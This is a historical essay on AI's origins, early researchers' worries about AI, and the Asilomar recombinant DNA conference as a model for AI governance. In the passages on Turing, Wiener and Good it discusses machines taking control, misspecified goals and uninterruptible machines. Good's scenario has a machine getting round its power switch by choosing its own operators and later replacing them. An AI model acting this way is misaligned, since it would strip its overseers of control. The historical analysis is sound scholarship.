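| Meeting | Place and date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Macy conferences | Mostly New York, 1946–1953 | Feedback in living things, machines and societies |
| Paris colloquium | January 1951 | Calculating machines and human thought |
| Session on learning machines | Los Angeles, March 1955 | Pattern recognition and chess by computer |
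| Symposium at the National Physical Laboratory | Teddington, England, November 1958 | Mechanisation of thought processes |

Treating the Macy conferences as AI's founding would change the field's apparent purpose the most. McCulloch chaired the series, and the participants included Wiener, the mathematician John von Neumann, and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson. They wanted a single account of goal-seeking in animals, machines and groups of people. AI's purpose would then be to understand purposeful systems, including society, and social scientists would be expected at its meetings. The later conferences on beneficial AI would look like a return to the field's original mix of disciplines.

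In Paris, Louis Couffignal, a French designer of calculating machines, brought computer builders together with people who studied the nervous system. Wiener played against an electromechanical chess machine that the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo had built decades earlier. A field that started this way would compare machines with brains, and a better machine would matter partly for what physiologists could learn from it.

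Of the other meetings that could be called AI's founding, the session in Los Angeles is the closest to Dartmouth in time and spirit. Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley had simulated a network of neuron-like elements on a computer and trained it to recognise patterns. Oliver Selfridge, who went to Dartmouth the next year, also spoke on pattern recognition, and Newell described a plan for a chess machine. The logician Walter Pitts commented that some of the speakers were imitating the nervous system while Newell preferred to imitate the mind, and he expected both approaches to lead to the same result. Anyone who now sees AI mainly as machine learning might prefer to date the field from this session. That would change the field's favoured method but not its purpose, because these speakers also wanted machines that could do more.

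A British government laboratory's 1958 meeting at Teddington included sessions on the implications for biology and industry, alongside papers on translation, speech recognition and learning. McCarthy presented a plan there for programs with common sense. If historians had chosen this meeting as AI's founding, the field would look more like a practical effort to mechanise particular kinds of mental work, with its uses discussed from the start.

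The usual choice of 1956 affects how AI's purpose appears. Of these five starting points, Dartmouth and Los Angeles make AI look most like a pursuit of capability for its own sake. But the same people attended several of the meetings. McCulloch, for example, was at New York, Paris, Dartmouth and Teddington. This overlap makes it doubtful that any one meeting started something the others had not.

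### Whom the founding account served

In the context Kline reconstructs, Dartmouth was where one group broke away from a discussion that cyberneticians had been having for a decade. That group then wrote the history from its own point of view.

Jonnie Penn goes further in *Inventing Intelligence*, his 2020 Cambridge doctoral thesis. He traces Simon's work to management science and operations research, McCarthy's to techniques for automatic coding, and Minsky's to cybernetics, and he relates all of it to the Cold War priorities of the American military and industry. He gives the most weight to Minsky's survey *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), which pulled the work together into a research agenda and, Penn argues, obscured its origins. If he is right, the founding account helped make a set of tools for managing organisations look like a new science of the mind.

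McCarthy's own recollection supports Penn, since he modelled the workshop on a summer study of a defence topic that he believed RAND had run. Newell also came to AI through RAND. But military money paid for a great deal of American computing in the 1950s, so this ancestry cannot by itself show what was distinctive about the purpose of AI.

*Conjoined Twins*, by the historian Thomas Haigh, focuses more on universities. Computer science was also new, and it had to persuade deans that it was more than a calculation service. AI gave it grand questions, and computer science departments gave AI researchers jobs and students. Computer science's highest honour, the Turing Award, went to Minsky in 1969, McCarthy in 1971, and Newell and Simon in 1975. It suited both fields to have a founding event that all four had attended.

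The three historians differ over what the usual account leaves out. Kline says it is mainly a rival body of ideas, and Penn says it is the institutions that wanted the work done. Haigh can start with the naming of the field in 1955 because he is tracing the history of the label, not of earlier work done under other labels. These accounts can all be partly true, but they differ on the field's purpose. In Penn's account, AI served someone's ends from the start, even though the proposal doesn't name any.

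Participants' memories did much to establish the popular account. Pamela McCorduck interviewed many of them for *Machines Who Think* (1979), an early and widely read history that treated the workshop as central. Dartmouth has since been the most consistent supporter of this account. Dartmouth's *The Research Conference Where AI Began* calls the summer the birth of the field, and Dan Rockmore, a mathematician there, told Hertog that "AI was born here at Dartmouth".

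Retellings have also simplified the sequence of events. American funding grew in the 1960s, and Görgen places the first "AI winter", a collapse of funding and confidence, in the 1970s, so the workshop's disappointing results did not cause it. Hertog, however, writes that when the workshop fell short of its goals, people dismissed AI as a pipe dream and research funding disappeared.

### AI@50

The college held its first big anniversary conference, "The Next Fifty Years", on 13–15 July 2006. Moor directed it and gave it three objectives: to celebrate the 1956 project, to assess how far AI had progressed, and to project where it was going "or should be going", a phrase that left room to discuss the field's aims.

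The largest known grant came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, which gave $200,000. The Dartmouth's *Daily Debriefing* (2006) quoted the agency's description of its own job, which was to pursue high-risk research that might bring dramatic advances for "traditional military roles and missions". The grant called for a report on the proceedings that would

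- analyse progress on AI's original challenges, and say whether they had proved easier or harder than expected and why;
- set out the main research challenges of the next fifty years and the breakthroughs they would need;
- relate these to developments in neighbouring subjects such as control theory and statistics.

All of this concerns capability, measured against the programme of 1955. DARPA's money also made it possible to invite 25 postdocs. In the printed programme, Dartmouth (2006) thanks DARPA for this and hopes that the postdocs will bring to AI research the same commitment and aspiration as the group of 1956.

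Five of the original participants came: McCarthy, Minsky, Solomonoff, Selfridge and More. The Dartmouth reported more than 40 presentations, most of them about the future. Geoffrey Hinton, later famous for deep learning, spoke on neural networks, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that a machine would pass Turing's test of conversation within 25 years. Moor told the newspaper that the pioneers had done some hard things early, while some easy ones were almost impossible. As an example, he said you can tell a machine that something is a stairway, but it doesn't think about going up or down.

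Ethics was one research topic among many on the programme. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson reviewed machine ethics, the effort to make machines that behave ethically, and Marcello Guarini spoke on computation and moral reasoning. J. Storrs Hall discussed self-improvement, one of the topics in the 1955 proposal. He presented both the view that a system could improve itself indefinitely, with a rapid rise in intelligence, and the view that this is a fallacy, and he noted half a century of failed attempts. Outside the talks, Solomonoff told the student newspaper that he often thought about technology making weapons easier to produce. He hoped that people would manage such dangers and that AI would help cure cancer and AIDS.

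### "What Must Remain Human?"

The conference of 29–31 October 2026 had a different stated purpose. Dartmouth's listed questions were where AI improves human judgment and where it falls short, where it should never replace that judgment, who is accountable when it fails, and what it costs. In Dartmouth's announcement (2026), the college's president, the cognitive scientist Sian Leah Beilock, contrasted the old question of whether machines could simulate intelligence at all with a new one: "How do we ensure AI enhances human judgment and doesn't replace it?"

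The contrast depends on a slightly altered account of the 1956 workshop. *Celebrating an AI Milestone and Guiding the Future* (Dartmouth News, 2026) likewise says the original group asked whether machines could think. The organisers assumed they could and asked how to build one that would. Presenting their assumption as an open question makes the workshop seem more philosophical than it was. It also makes the new theme look like the next question in a series, although the 1956 group could have asked about accountability as well as how to build the machines.

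Dartmouth's *Conference Schedule* put "discipline-specific sessions" on the first day, including medicine, engineering design, energy, security and rural investment, and a "broader conversation" on the second. Mira Murati, who founded the AI company Thinking Machines, opened the programme with a session called "The Future of Building is Human". Senator Kirsten Gillibrand discussed how to govern AI. Google DeepMind, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic each had someone on the programme. Although the conference was about what humans must do, a special AI at 70 Award went to Yann LeCun, who is known for making machines more capable and won the Turing Award for work on deep learning. Dartmouth said the award would honour a body of work that had shaped the field's course.

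No session on the first day, or on the second day up to mid-afternoon, had alignment in its title. The closest were "Human Agency in a World of Powerful AI", with Michael Breen of Anthropic, and a session on biological risk. Judgment and accountability came up far more often, including in a session for engineers called "Who Signs the Drawing?" Most of the questions at Dartmouth were about which decisions to hand to a system and whom to blame afterwards, which is a different problem from alignment.

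According to Dartmouth, Sasha Baker of OpenAI told the session on international security that a US Defense Department directive requires appropriate human judgment in the use of autonomous weapons, and that in the American way of war there is always an accountable commander. James Patton Rogers pointed out that the United Nations had discussed lethal autonomous weapons for a decade with limited progress on regulation. When someone in the audience asked about nuclear weapons as a model, Baker replied that the comparison soon fails. She said governments can control the scarce material and knowledge that a nuclear weapon requires, but with AI "we're probably already past that point". Her two answers are slightly in tension, because the directive binds only one country's armed forces and she thought nobody could confine AI to one country.

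The college had its own dispute about human judgment that month. In the August announcement, the provost, Santiago Schnell, said that people would make choices about how AI is developed and used. He later resigned over his use of AI in writing, and by 30 October a Semafor editor, Reed Albergotti, was arguing that the resignation was unwarranted. *The Promise and Perils of AI* (2026), which relays the press coverage, reports Albergotti's view that the writings rested on Schnell's own ideas, although Schnell had not disclosed using AI in articles for journals that prohibit it. An opinion piece in the student newspaper called such use by faculty a serious violation. The newspaper had relied on an AI detector, and detectors make mistakes. Still, the case raised the conference's own question of where a tool may stand in for a person's work, and people at the college disagreed on the answer.

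### What a university's theme is evidence of

The workshop's anniversaries at Dartmouth in 2006 and 2026 seem easy to compare, since both marked the same founding event in the same town. The 2006 question, from a funder, was how far AI had come towards its original goals, while the 2026 hosts asked what people should keep for themselves.

But AI@50 was mostly a research meeting, where people who worked on vision, logic or learning described their work to one another, while the 2026 conference was a public event with a senator, a bank's finance chief and a musician. Part of the change in theme comes from this change in guests. A research meeting at Dartmouth in 2026 might have had themes much closer to those of 2006, and people at a public forum in 2006 might have worried about jobs and weapons, as Solomonoff did when a student reporter asked him.

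The guests were not a fair sample of the field either. Of the 17 people in Dartmouth's *Featured Speakers* (2026), 14 are graduates of the college or work there. That is a sensible way to fill a programme, and the college said that its speakers did not all see AI the same way, but the list reflects Dartmouth's connections more than AI researchers' views on what their work is for.

The participants did not come up with the theme either. Dartmouth published the statement of purpose before the event, and the version posted afterwards is nearly the same text in the past tense. It therefore records what the organisers planned and is little evidence of what participants said on the day.

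Two weeks earlier, Dartmouth's business school held its own anniversary conference in Mountain View, California, to "return to the question they first asked" in 1956 and to take up new ones (Tuck School of Business, 2026). The event was open to students, alumni, parents and staff, but not to the general public. The school promised sessions with people "making real decisions in the AI era" and structured networking between students and alumni. The New Hampshire conference, held the same month for a different audience, moved on from the original question.

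The 2026 theme would be stronger evidence about the field if Dartmouth had had more to lose by choosing it. By then, a university with students to teach and parents to reassure had good reason to talk about human judgment, whether or not AI researchers had changed their aims. The DARPA grant of 2006 is somewhat better evidence, because an agency with its own mission paid for answers to particular questions, and those questions were about capability. The 2026 programme establishes only that people from the leading AI companies were willing to appear under a title about what their products should not do, a question that the 2006 programme did not raise with the people building the systems.

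## Did early AI researchers worry about where their work would lead?

Several early AI researchers did worry, and said so in print, although people often describe concern about AI's outcomes as a product of the twenty-first century. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2012), compiled a timeline of arguments that AI might be catastrophic, from an 1863 essay by the novelist Samuel Butler to 1993. Half of its dozen main authors wrote fiction, so the timeline is little evidence of what AI researchers thought unless one looks at who the other half were and what they wanted done.

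Alan Turing is the earliest clear case of a researcher who worried about where AI would lead. In a BBC talk in May 1951, he said that if machines came to think better than people, humanity should feel greatly humbled, even if it could keep them subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. He thought the danger was remote, but that it would probably arrive within a thousand years if it came at all. He went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for a radio discussion programme. There he thought machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

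The May talk was part of a series by five British computer pioneers. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, found that the speakers repeatedly reassured listeners that they were not building electronic brains, though Turing was something of an exception. Douglas Hartree, a mathematical physicist at Cambridge, said that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly". He cited Ada Lovelace, who had written in the nineteenth century that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do.

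Scholars disagree about how serious Turing was. Some think he was joking, and others think he was satirizing intellectuals who feared for their own standing. He did predict that such people would oppose the machines, and he reassured them that they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. He proposed no safeguard and did not suggest that anyone stop work on the machines. The talks show that British radio aired the idea of losing control to machines five years before the Dartmouth workshop, but they are weaker evidence that Turing worried about it.

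### Wiener's argument and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener certainly was worried. Bynum, in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, describes how he began to write and lecture on the social and ethical effects of automatic machines soon after the Second World War. His most careful statement is Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in the journal Science. The argument has four premises:

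1. Machines do some tasks so much faster than people that people may understand what a machine did only long after it has finished.
2. A machine that improves its own strategy by learning leaves its designers with less understanding of how it reaches its conclusions.
3. A machine pursues the goal it has, which may differ from the goal its owners meant.
4. Stopping a machine in time takes information as well as a switch, because people who cannot tell that something is going wrong do not know when to intervene.

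Wiener concluded that people who start a machine they cannot effectively interrupt had "better be quite sure" that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell later took up this warning, which *Toward Ethical AIED* (2022) calls "to date largely disregarded".

Wiener supported his second premise with the checkers programs at IBM, where Arthur Samuel worked. He described a program that scores each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as pieces gained and mobility. Between games it reviews the record of past play and looks for the weights that best separate wins from losses. After 10 to 20 hours of this it could beat its programmer. Wiener inferred that these machines escape their makers' "completely effective control", but the checkers example alone doesn't support this. A man who loses to his own program can no longer predict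 it, but he can still switch it off. Wiener needed his premises about speed and information to get from failing to predict a machine to failing to control it.

Wiener illustrated the third premise with *The Monkey's Paw*, a horror story in which a man wishes on a talisman for £200 and receives exactly that sum as compensation for his son's death in a factory. His real-world case was a machine that learns to wage nuclear war. It would have to train on war games, because fighting enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice national survival.

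Samuel, who had been at Dartmouth in 1956, replied to Wiener in Science that September. In the version abridged in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that "a machine is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified. Unless the machine malfunctions, he held, its output contains only what people put in. Hartree had taken the same position in 1951, and Wiener had opened his article by rejecting it.

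Samuel was right that code and data are enough to explain a program's behaviour, without any will. But Wiener had also partly invited Samuel's reply. One of his tales, about a genie who has vowed to kill the fisherman who frees him, concerns a hostile will rather than wishes granted too literally. He also compared machines to slaves cleverer than their masters, and thought that rising machine intelligence brought Butler's prophecy of machine rule closer.

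But the core of Wiener's argument doesn't depend on machines having a will. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory does what the owner asked. Samuel's own phrase about subsidiary intentions points to the difficulty, since a programmer can specify every rule without having worked out all the consequences. Both men could be right, because Samuel was mostly addressing where a machine's intentions come from, while Wiener was mostly addressing whether anyone could foresee the results in time.

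Wiener's bottle factory is a poor example of a machine acting too fast for people to intervene, because the owner had six months to look in the warehouse. Samuel would have called that a human failing, and Wiener could have agreed, since his warning was meant for the people using the machines.

Samuel remained critical of Wiener later in life. In comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later writings as "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and his fears as largely unjustified. But he also endorsed Wiener's 1952 view that machines threaten people only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". A badly chosen purpose is one such shortcoming, so the two men disagreed less than Samuel's tone suggests. Wiener's warning concerned fast learning machines in charge of something irreversible, and twenty years of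 computers that mainly processed information had not tested it.

Samuel did think about what AI was for. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and described it as a serious attempt to deal with problems that "should, in all justice, be delegated to machines". This was a claim about AI's benefit, which the 1955 proposal had not made. The general public was hearing about the question too. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a feature in the business magazine Fortune, opened with the sorcerer's apprentice, another of Wiener's illustrations.

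### Good's last invention

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, was both worried about intelligent machines and impatient to see them built. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

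The first step follows from the definition, but the intelligence explosion does not. Each new design might be only slightly better than the last, or take longer to find, and then progress would level off, so Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. His proviso is also circular, because people would rely on the machine to tell them how to control it, but could not trust its advice until someone had made it trustworthy.

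Good had already written in a 1959 paper, quoted by lukeprog, that the outcome might be utopia or "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Good (1962) sketched a route in which someone would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard and then, at much greater cost, one with that of a human baby. They would then educate the second machine, teach it how it was made and ask it for a better design.

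By 1970 Good wanted an association to consider the implications and safeguards, and hoped that people would have discussed both thoroughly by 1980. He explained why Turing's power switch might fail. The machine could recommend its own operators, ensure that they were well paid and choose older men who did not mind losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. Good concluded that people should pay attention to the machine's motivation. In 1982 he suggested that, since philosophers had not settled ethics in 2,500 years, people might build the machine first and then ask it about ethics. This is hard to reconcile with his advice of 1959, because a machine with bad aims would be a poor source of ethics.

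None of this made Good want to slow down. He opened the 1965 paper by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, then offered a theory of how the brain works that might help someone build one. He thought it more likely than not that one would be built before 2000. In a 1988 passage that lukeprog also quotes, the roboticist Hans Moravec likewise saw the stakes as a reason to hurry. He accepted that intelligent machines threaten human existence, but argued that a culture has to grow quickly to survive viruses, asteroids and other disasters.

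### Weizenbaum's prohibitions and McCarthy's review

Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT objected to some things machines might do, even if they did them exactly as intended. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that holds a typed conversation by rearranging the user's own words. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that he meant it as a platform for studying how people interpret what they read, but that the public saw only DOCTOR, the script that imitated a psychotherapist. He was already uneasy about trust in computers, and wrote that people who base important decisions on computer output are rather like ELIZA's users, because they must keep judging whether to believe it.

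In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum went much further, arguing that there are things computers ought not to do even if they can. He ruled out two kinds of project. One was replacing a person in a role that calls for respect, understanding and love, such as psychotherapy. The other was any project with irreversible side effects that nobody can entirely foresee, unless it meets a pressing human need that nothing else can meet. He applied the second rule to automatic speech recognition, which the US Defense Department was then funding, and he feared it would make eavesdropping on telephone calls cheap. Accepting this rule would have clearly changed the field's purpose, because researchers would have had to abandon promising work over what it might do to people.

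In his review, *An Unreasonable Book* (1976), John McCarthy called the book moralistic and incoherent, and warned that moralising that is both vehement and vague invites abuse by people in authority. He had a point about vagueness. Almost any new technology has side effects that nobody can entirely foresee, so a great deal depends on who decides which needs are pressing.

Towards the end of the review, however, McCarthy set out the worries he considered genuine, including what would motivate a human-level AI and whether achieving it would be good for humanity. He thought it would have whatever motivations people chose to give it. He recommended that they begin by having it only answer questions, and that they ask for a full picture of the consequences of different actions instead of asking how to reach a fixed goal. This advice is very close to Wiener's warning, although McCarthy had named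 the field partly to distance himself from Wiener. McCarthy also accepted that people might decide not to use full AI once they knew what it would do, but he disagreed with Weizenbaum over whether anyone should forbid the research beforehand.

### Individuals without an institution

Two other participants in the 1956 Dartmouth meeting wrote in the 1980s about where AI might lead. In a 1984 afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, Marvin Minsky warned that the more freedom people give a servant in how to carry out a wish, the more they risk accidents. In *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence: Reflections on Social Effects* (1985), Ray Solomonoff counted the field's founding at Dartmouth as the first of seven milestones, with six still to come. The last was a machine many times as capable as the whole community of computer scientists.

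Solomonoff's central argument gives Good's explosion some arithmetic. Suppose that a research community of fixed size takes *T* years to double the computing power that a given sum of money buys. If machines then do the research, twice the power means twice the research effort, and the next doubling takes half as long:

*T* + *T*/2 + *T*/4 + … = 2*T*

Infinitely many doublings would fit into 2*T* years. Solomonoff called the end of this series the infinity point, and noted that such infinities usually mean the equations no longer apply. The result also depends on effort turning into progress at a constant rate, which nobody had shown. His recommendations were largely about how society could make good use of such rapid growth, rather than how to prevent a disaster.

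Some of the people who raised these concerns worked in AI themselves. Weizenbaum, Minsky, McCarthy and Solomonoff clearly belonged to the field, although Turing died before it had a name, Wiener had no part in it and Good was a statistician. Before 2000 they lacked organised support. No AI laboratory or major funder appears to have had a standing programme on controlling advanced AI, and the association Good asked for had not been formed by his date of 1980. Discussion of machine takeover continued largely outside the laboratories, on mailing lists and in essays such as Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which quotes Good's argument.

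Researchers did organise around more immediate dangers. The US military's Strategic Computing Initiative, which began in 1983, paid for AI research aimed at an autonomous land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, founded in the early 1980s with the AI researcher Terry Winograd among its leaders, criticised the programme and objected to trusting computers with decisions about nuclear war. But the group campaigned on computing in general and did not fund AI research.

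*The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)* (1994), a conference paper by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, was the nearest thing to a technical agenda. It considered software agents that plan their own actions and might destroy a user's files on the way to a goal. Weld and Etzioni proposed giving the planner two extra kinds of instruction, one listing conditions it must not disturb and another listing conditions it must restore when it has finished. This was a practical answer to Wiener's concern about machines that follow instructions too literally. They presented the paper at the main American AI conference, but it did not start a field.

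Researchers founded the society that ran that conference, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, in 1979. Allen Newell was its first president, and Minsky and McCarthy were among his successors. It was renamed the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in 2007. Its description of itself begins with scientific understanding of "the mechanisms underlying thought and intelligent behavior and their embodiment in machines". The current text adds that the association aims to promote research in AI and its "responsible use". Versions from around 2000 lack that phrase and go on to public understanding and the training of practitioners. The association seems to have added it after the change of name, though the exact year is uncertain. The phrase concerns how AI is used, whereas Weizenbaum had thought that some of the research itself was irresponsible.

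## Why did AI researchers model a meeting on the 1975 Asilomar conference?

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of the AAAI, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. It brought worries that Wiener, Good and Weizenbaum had raised as individuals before the field's main professional society. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast where biologists had agreed in 1975 on safety rules for a new kind of experiment. The AI researchers took much less from the biologists than the choice of venue suggests. They wrote no rules, and they mostly saw no emergency.

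### A pause on two kinds of experiment

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, with genes from bacteria. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop, and one of the teachers, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports that Pollack called it a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Pollack feared the joined DNA might end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and cause cancer there. Berg consulted colleagues and decided not to put the DNA into bacteria.

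Two years later Herbert Boyer, of the University of California in San Francisco, described a far easier method that worked with DNA from any two organisms. Scientists who heard him asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the academy appointed a committee under Berg. In July 1974 its 11 members published a letter in Science. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

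- giving bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that such bacteria did not already have;
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as the small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another.

They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay worthwhile science.

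Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The committee had asked for fairly little. In *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for a non-profit that works on risks from AI, Grace (2015) found that the committee kept its list short partly so that others would accept it.

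### Four levels of containment

The meeting took place on 24–27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from other countries and 21 from the press. The organisers invited people who were doing or planning the research, people the session chairmen picked, and experts on the hazards. In *The Law-Science Interface in Public Policy Decisionmaking*, the law professor Harold Green says he was one of only five nonscientists invited, presumably not counting the reporters.

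The participants had to decide whether to end the moratorium, and on what terms. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead, with containment that matched the estimated risk as closely as possible. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment.

| Level | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
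|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Biologists can assess the hazard and expect it to be very small | Laboratory coats, no food or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | The organism is new but unlikely to be more harmful than its parent | No pipetting by mouth, staff access only, safety cabinets for work that produces sprays |
| Moderate | The organism might well cause disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, host bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
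| High | The disease or disruption could be severe | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested hosts |

An experiment's level on this scale depended mostly on where the DNA came from. Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature needed only the minimal level. DNA from mammals and birds called for the moderate level and a weakened host, because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. Some experiments were too dangerous for any existing facility, and the organisers said nobody should yet clone DNA from highly dangerous germs, clone toxin genes, or grow more than 10 litres of a culture whose products might do harm.

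The weakened hosts were bacteria meant to die outside the laboratory, so that a spill would be much less dangerous. Biologists worked on designs for them in unscheduled workshops during the conference, but the strain of *E. coli* they later relied on was hardier than they believed.

The participants reached agreement late and under some pressure. On the last evening another law professor, Roger Dworkin, told them what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research injured someone, and many people later said he had frightened the audience into producing rules. The organisers drafted a statement that night. Grace writes that the organisers had hoped to avoid a vote because they expected no consensus. The participants insisted on one and passed the recommendations by a large majority, though James Watson, Stanley Cohen and Joshua Lederberg voted against them. The organisers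 then redrafted the text, and some participants disliked the changes.

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the conference by ruling out discussion of weapons and of the use of the new methods for genetic engineering. He thought values and politics would obscure the technical questions about genetic engineering. A session on law and ethics dealt with the laboratory work itself. But one working group wrote a warning about military uses and recommended that states ban them by treaty.

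### How the recommendations became guidelines

The conference's recommendations were not binding. On 23 June 1976, Donald Fredrickson, the director of the NIH, replaced them with guidelines that had force. According to an NIH (1976) press release, a scientific committee debated three drafts in public meetings during the 16 months in between. Fredrickson then took advice from a wider group that included consultants on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment. The final guidelines were stricter than what the scientists had proposed at Asilomar.

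The guidelines applied to the agency's own laboratories and to everyone who worked on its grants and contracts. The original version did not bind anyone else (Congressional Research Service, 1982), but companies chose to comply. The agency revised the guidelines nearly 30 times in the following decades and removed most of the restrictions as experiments turned out to be harmless.

The purpose of molecular biology stayed the same throughout. The organisers wanted the experiments to resume, and they made containment part of experimental design.

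### Self-restraint or self-interest?

Berg always regarded the conference as a success. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) argues that scientists gained the public's trust because they themselves warned about work they badly wanted to do, and let reporters watch them argue. They offered a plan before entrenched opposition could form and avoided restrictive national laws. Hundreds of millions of experiments followed without any documented harm to public health.

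The safety record is weaker evidence for the conference than it looks. Biologists later learned that organisms exchange DNA in nature all the time, and Grace concludes that the dangers were close to non-existent. The precautions would probably have helped somewhat against a real danger, but nobody knows whether they would have been enough. She points out that halving the rate at which organisms escape halves the harm from a germ that causes stomach ache, but only delays the disaster if a single escape could destroy civilisation. The conference did improve general laboratory safety, which had been poor. Newcomers from other fields had been handling microbes in ways that shocked people with training.

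Critics of Asilomar mostly object to who made the decisions and what those people were willing to discuss. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that Asilomar's legacy is its approach to self-regulation rather than any particular rule. In a passage reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he argues that this approach may secure public acquiescence and scientific autonomy for a while but ends in distrust. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) summarises similar criticism going back to the 1970s. Hurlbut holds that in a democracy, collective ideas of the public good should shape a technology, not only the people who stand to profit from it. He and Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how science relates to law and politics, have proposed new global institutions to bring in a wider range of views. Berg agrees with his critics that the scientists kept control and avoided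 legislation, but he considers this an achievement.

Berg defends the narrow agenda by arguing that gene therapy and modified crops were still far off, and that scientists could deal with them when they came closer. His argument is reasonable for those two subjects but less convincing for commerce. Stanford had applied for a patent on Boyer and Cohen's method a few months before the conference, and Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, notes that companies had representatives in the room. Another reason for doubt is that Berg, Watson and the organiser Maxine Singer all remarked that scientists tended to think their own experiments safe and other people's risky.

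Events after 1975 are hard to reconcile with Berg's account of public trust. Fredrickson, who had to deal with the consequences, describes about five years of recriminations, with town meetings, bills in Congress and attempts to stop the research in court. The city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily banned the research, then set up a review board made up mostly of nonscientists. This partly supports Hurlbut, although the public might have fought just as hard if it had been invited from the start. His criticism applies more to the conference than to the guidelines, because the agency consulted outsiders before issuing them.

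Some of the original organisers took part in a follow-up meeting in 2000. According to Blue and Hogan, participants agreed that the Asilomar model no longer suited biotechnology, because opinion had polarised and money had given scientists conflicts of interest.

### What the fiftieth anniversary made of AI

In February 2025 the historian Luis Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy brought 300 people from six continents to Asilomar for a four-day meeting called "The Spirit of Asilomar", as the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* recounts. The use of AI in biotechnology was one of its five themes. The reviewer worried that AI would make it easier to turn biology into weapons. Biological weapons were among the subjects Baltimore had excluded in 1975.

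Another theme concerned organisms released on purpose, such as modified crops. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, by one of that theme's organisers, criticises the thinking of 1975 for equating containment with safety. Containment does not help with a product meant to leave the laboratory. The same difficulty arises with AI, since companies build most AI systems to release them.

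### The AI panel of 2009

The AAAI asked its panel to report on "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures" and to consider whether research guidelines, or policies constraining what autonomous systems do, would be useful. The AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panel members, nearly all of them prominent AI researchers, and names 19 people in a photograph of the meeting on 21–22 February. One panel member, Oren Etzioni, had co-written the 1994 paper on software agents that might destroy their users' files.

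Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Horvitz and Selman (2009) explained in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that they picked Asilomar mainly because it is "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They also liked the association with scientists who take responsibility for the effects of their work, and they hoped to write a report as crisp and readable as the biologists'. "However, the symbolism stops there," they added. The biologists had met during a moratorium, amid sudden advances, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" at a pace its own researchers found somewhat disappointing.

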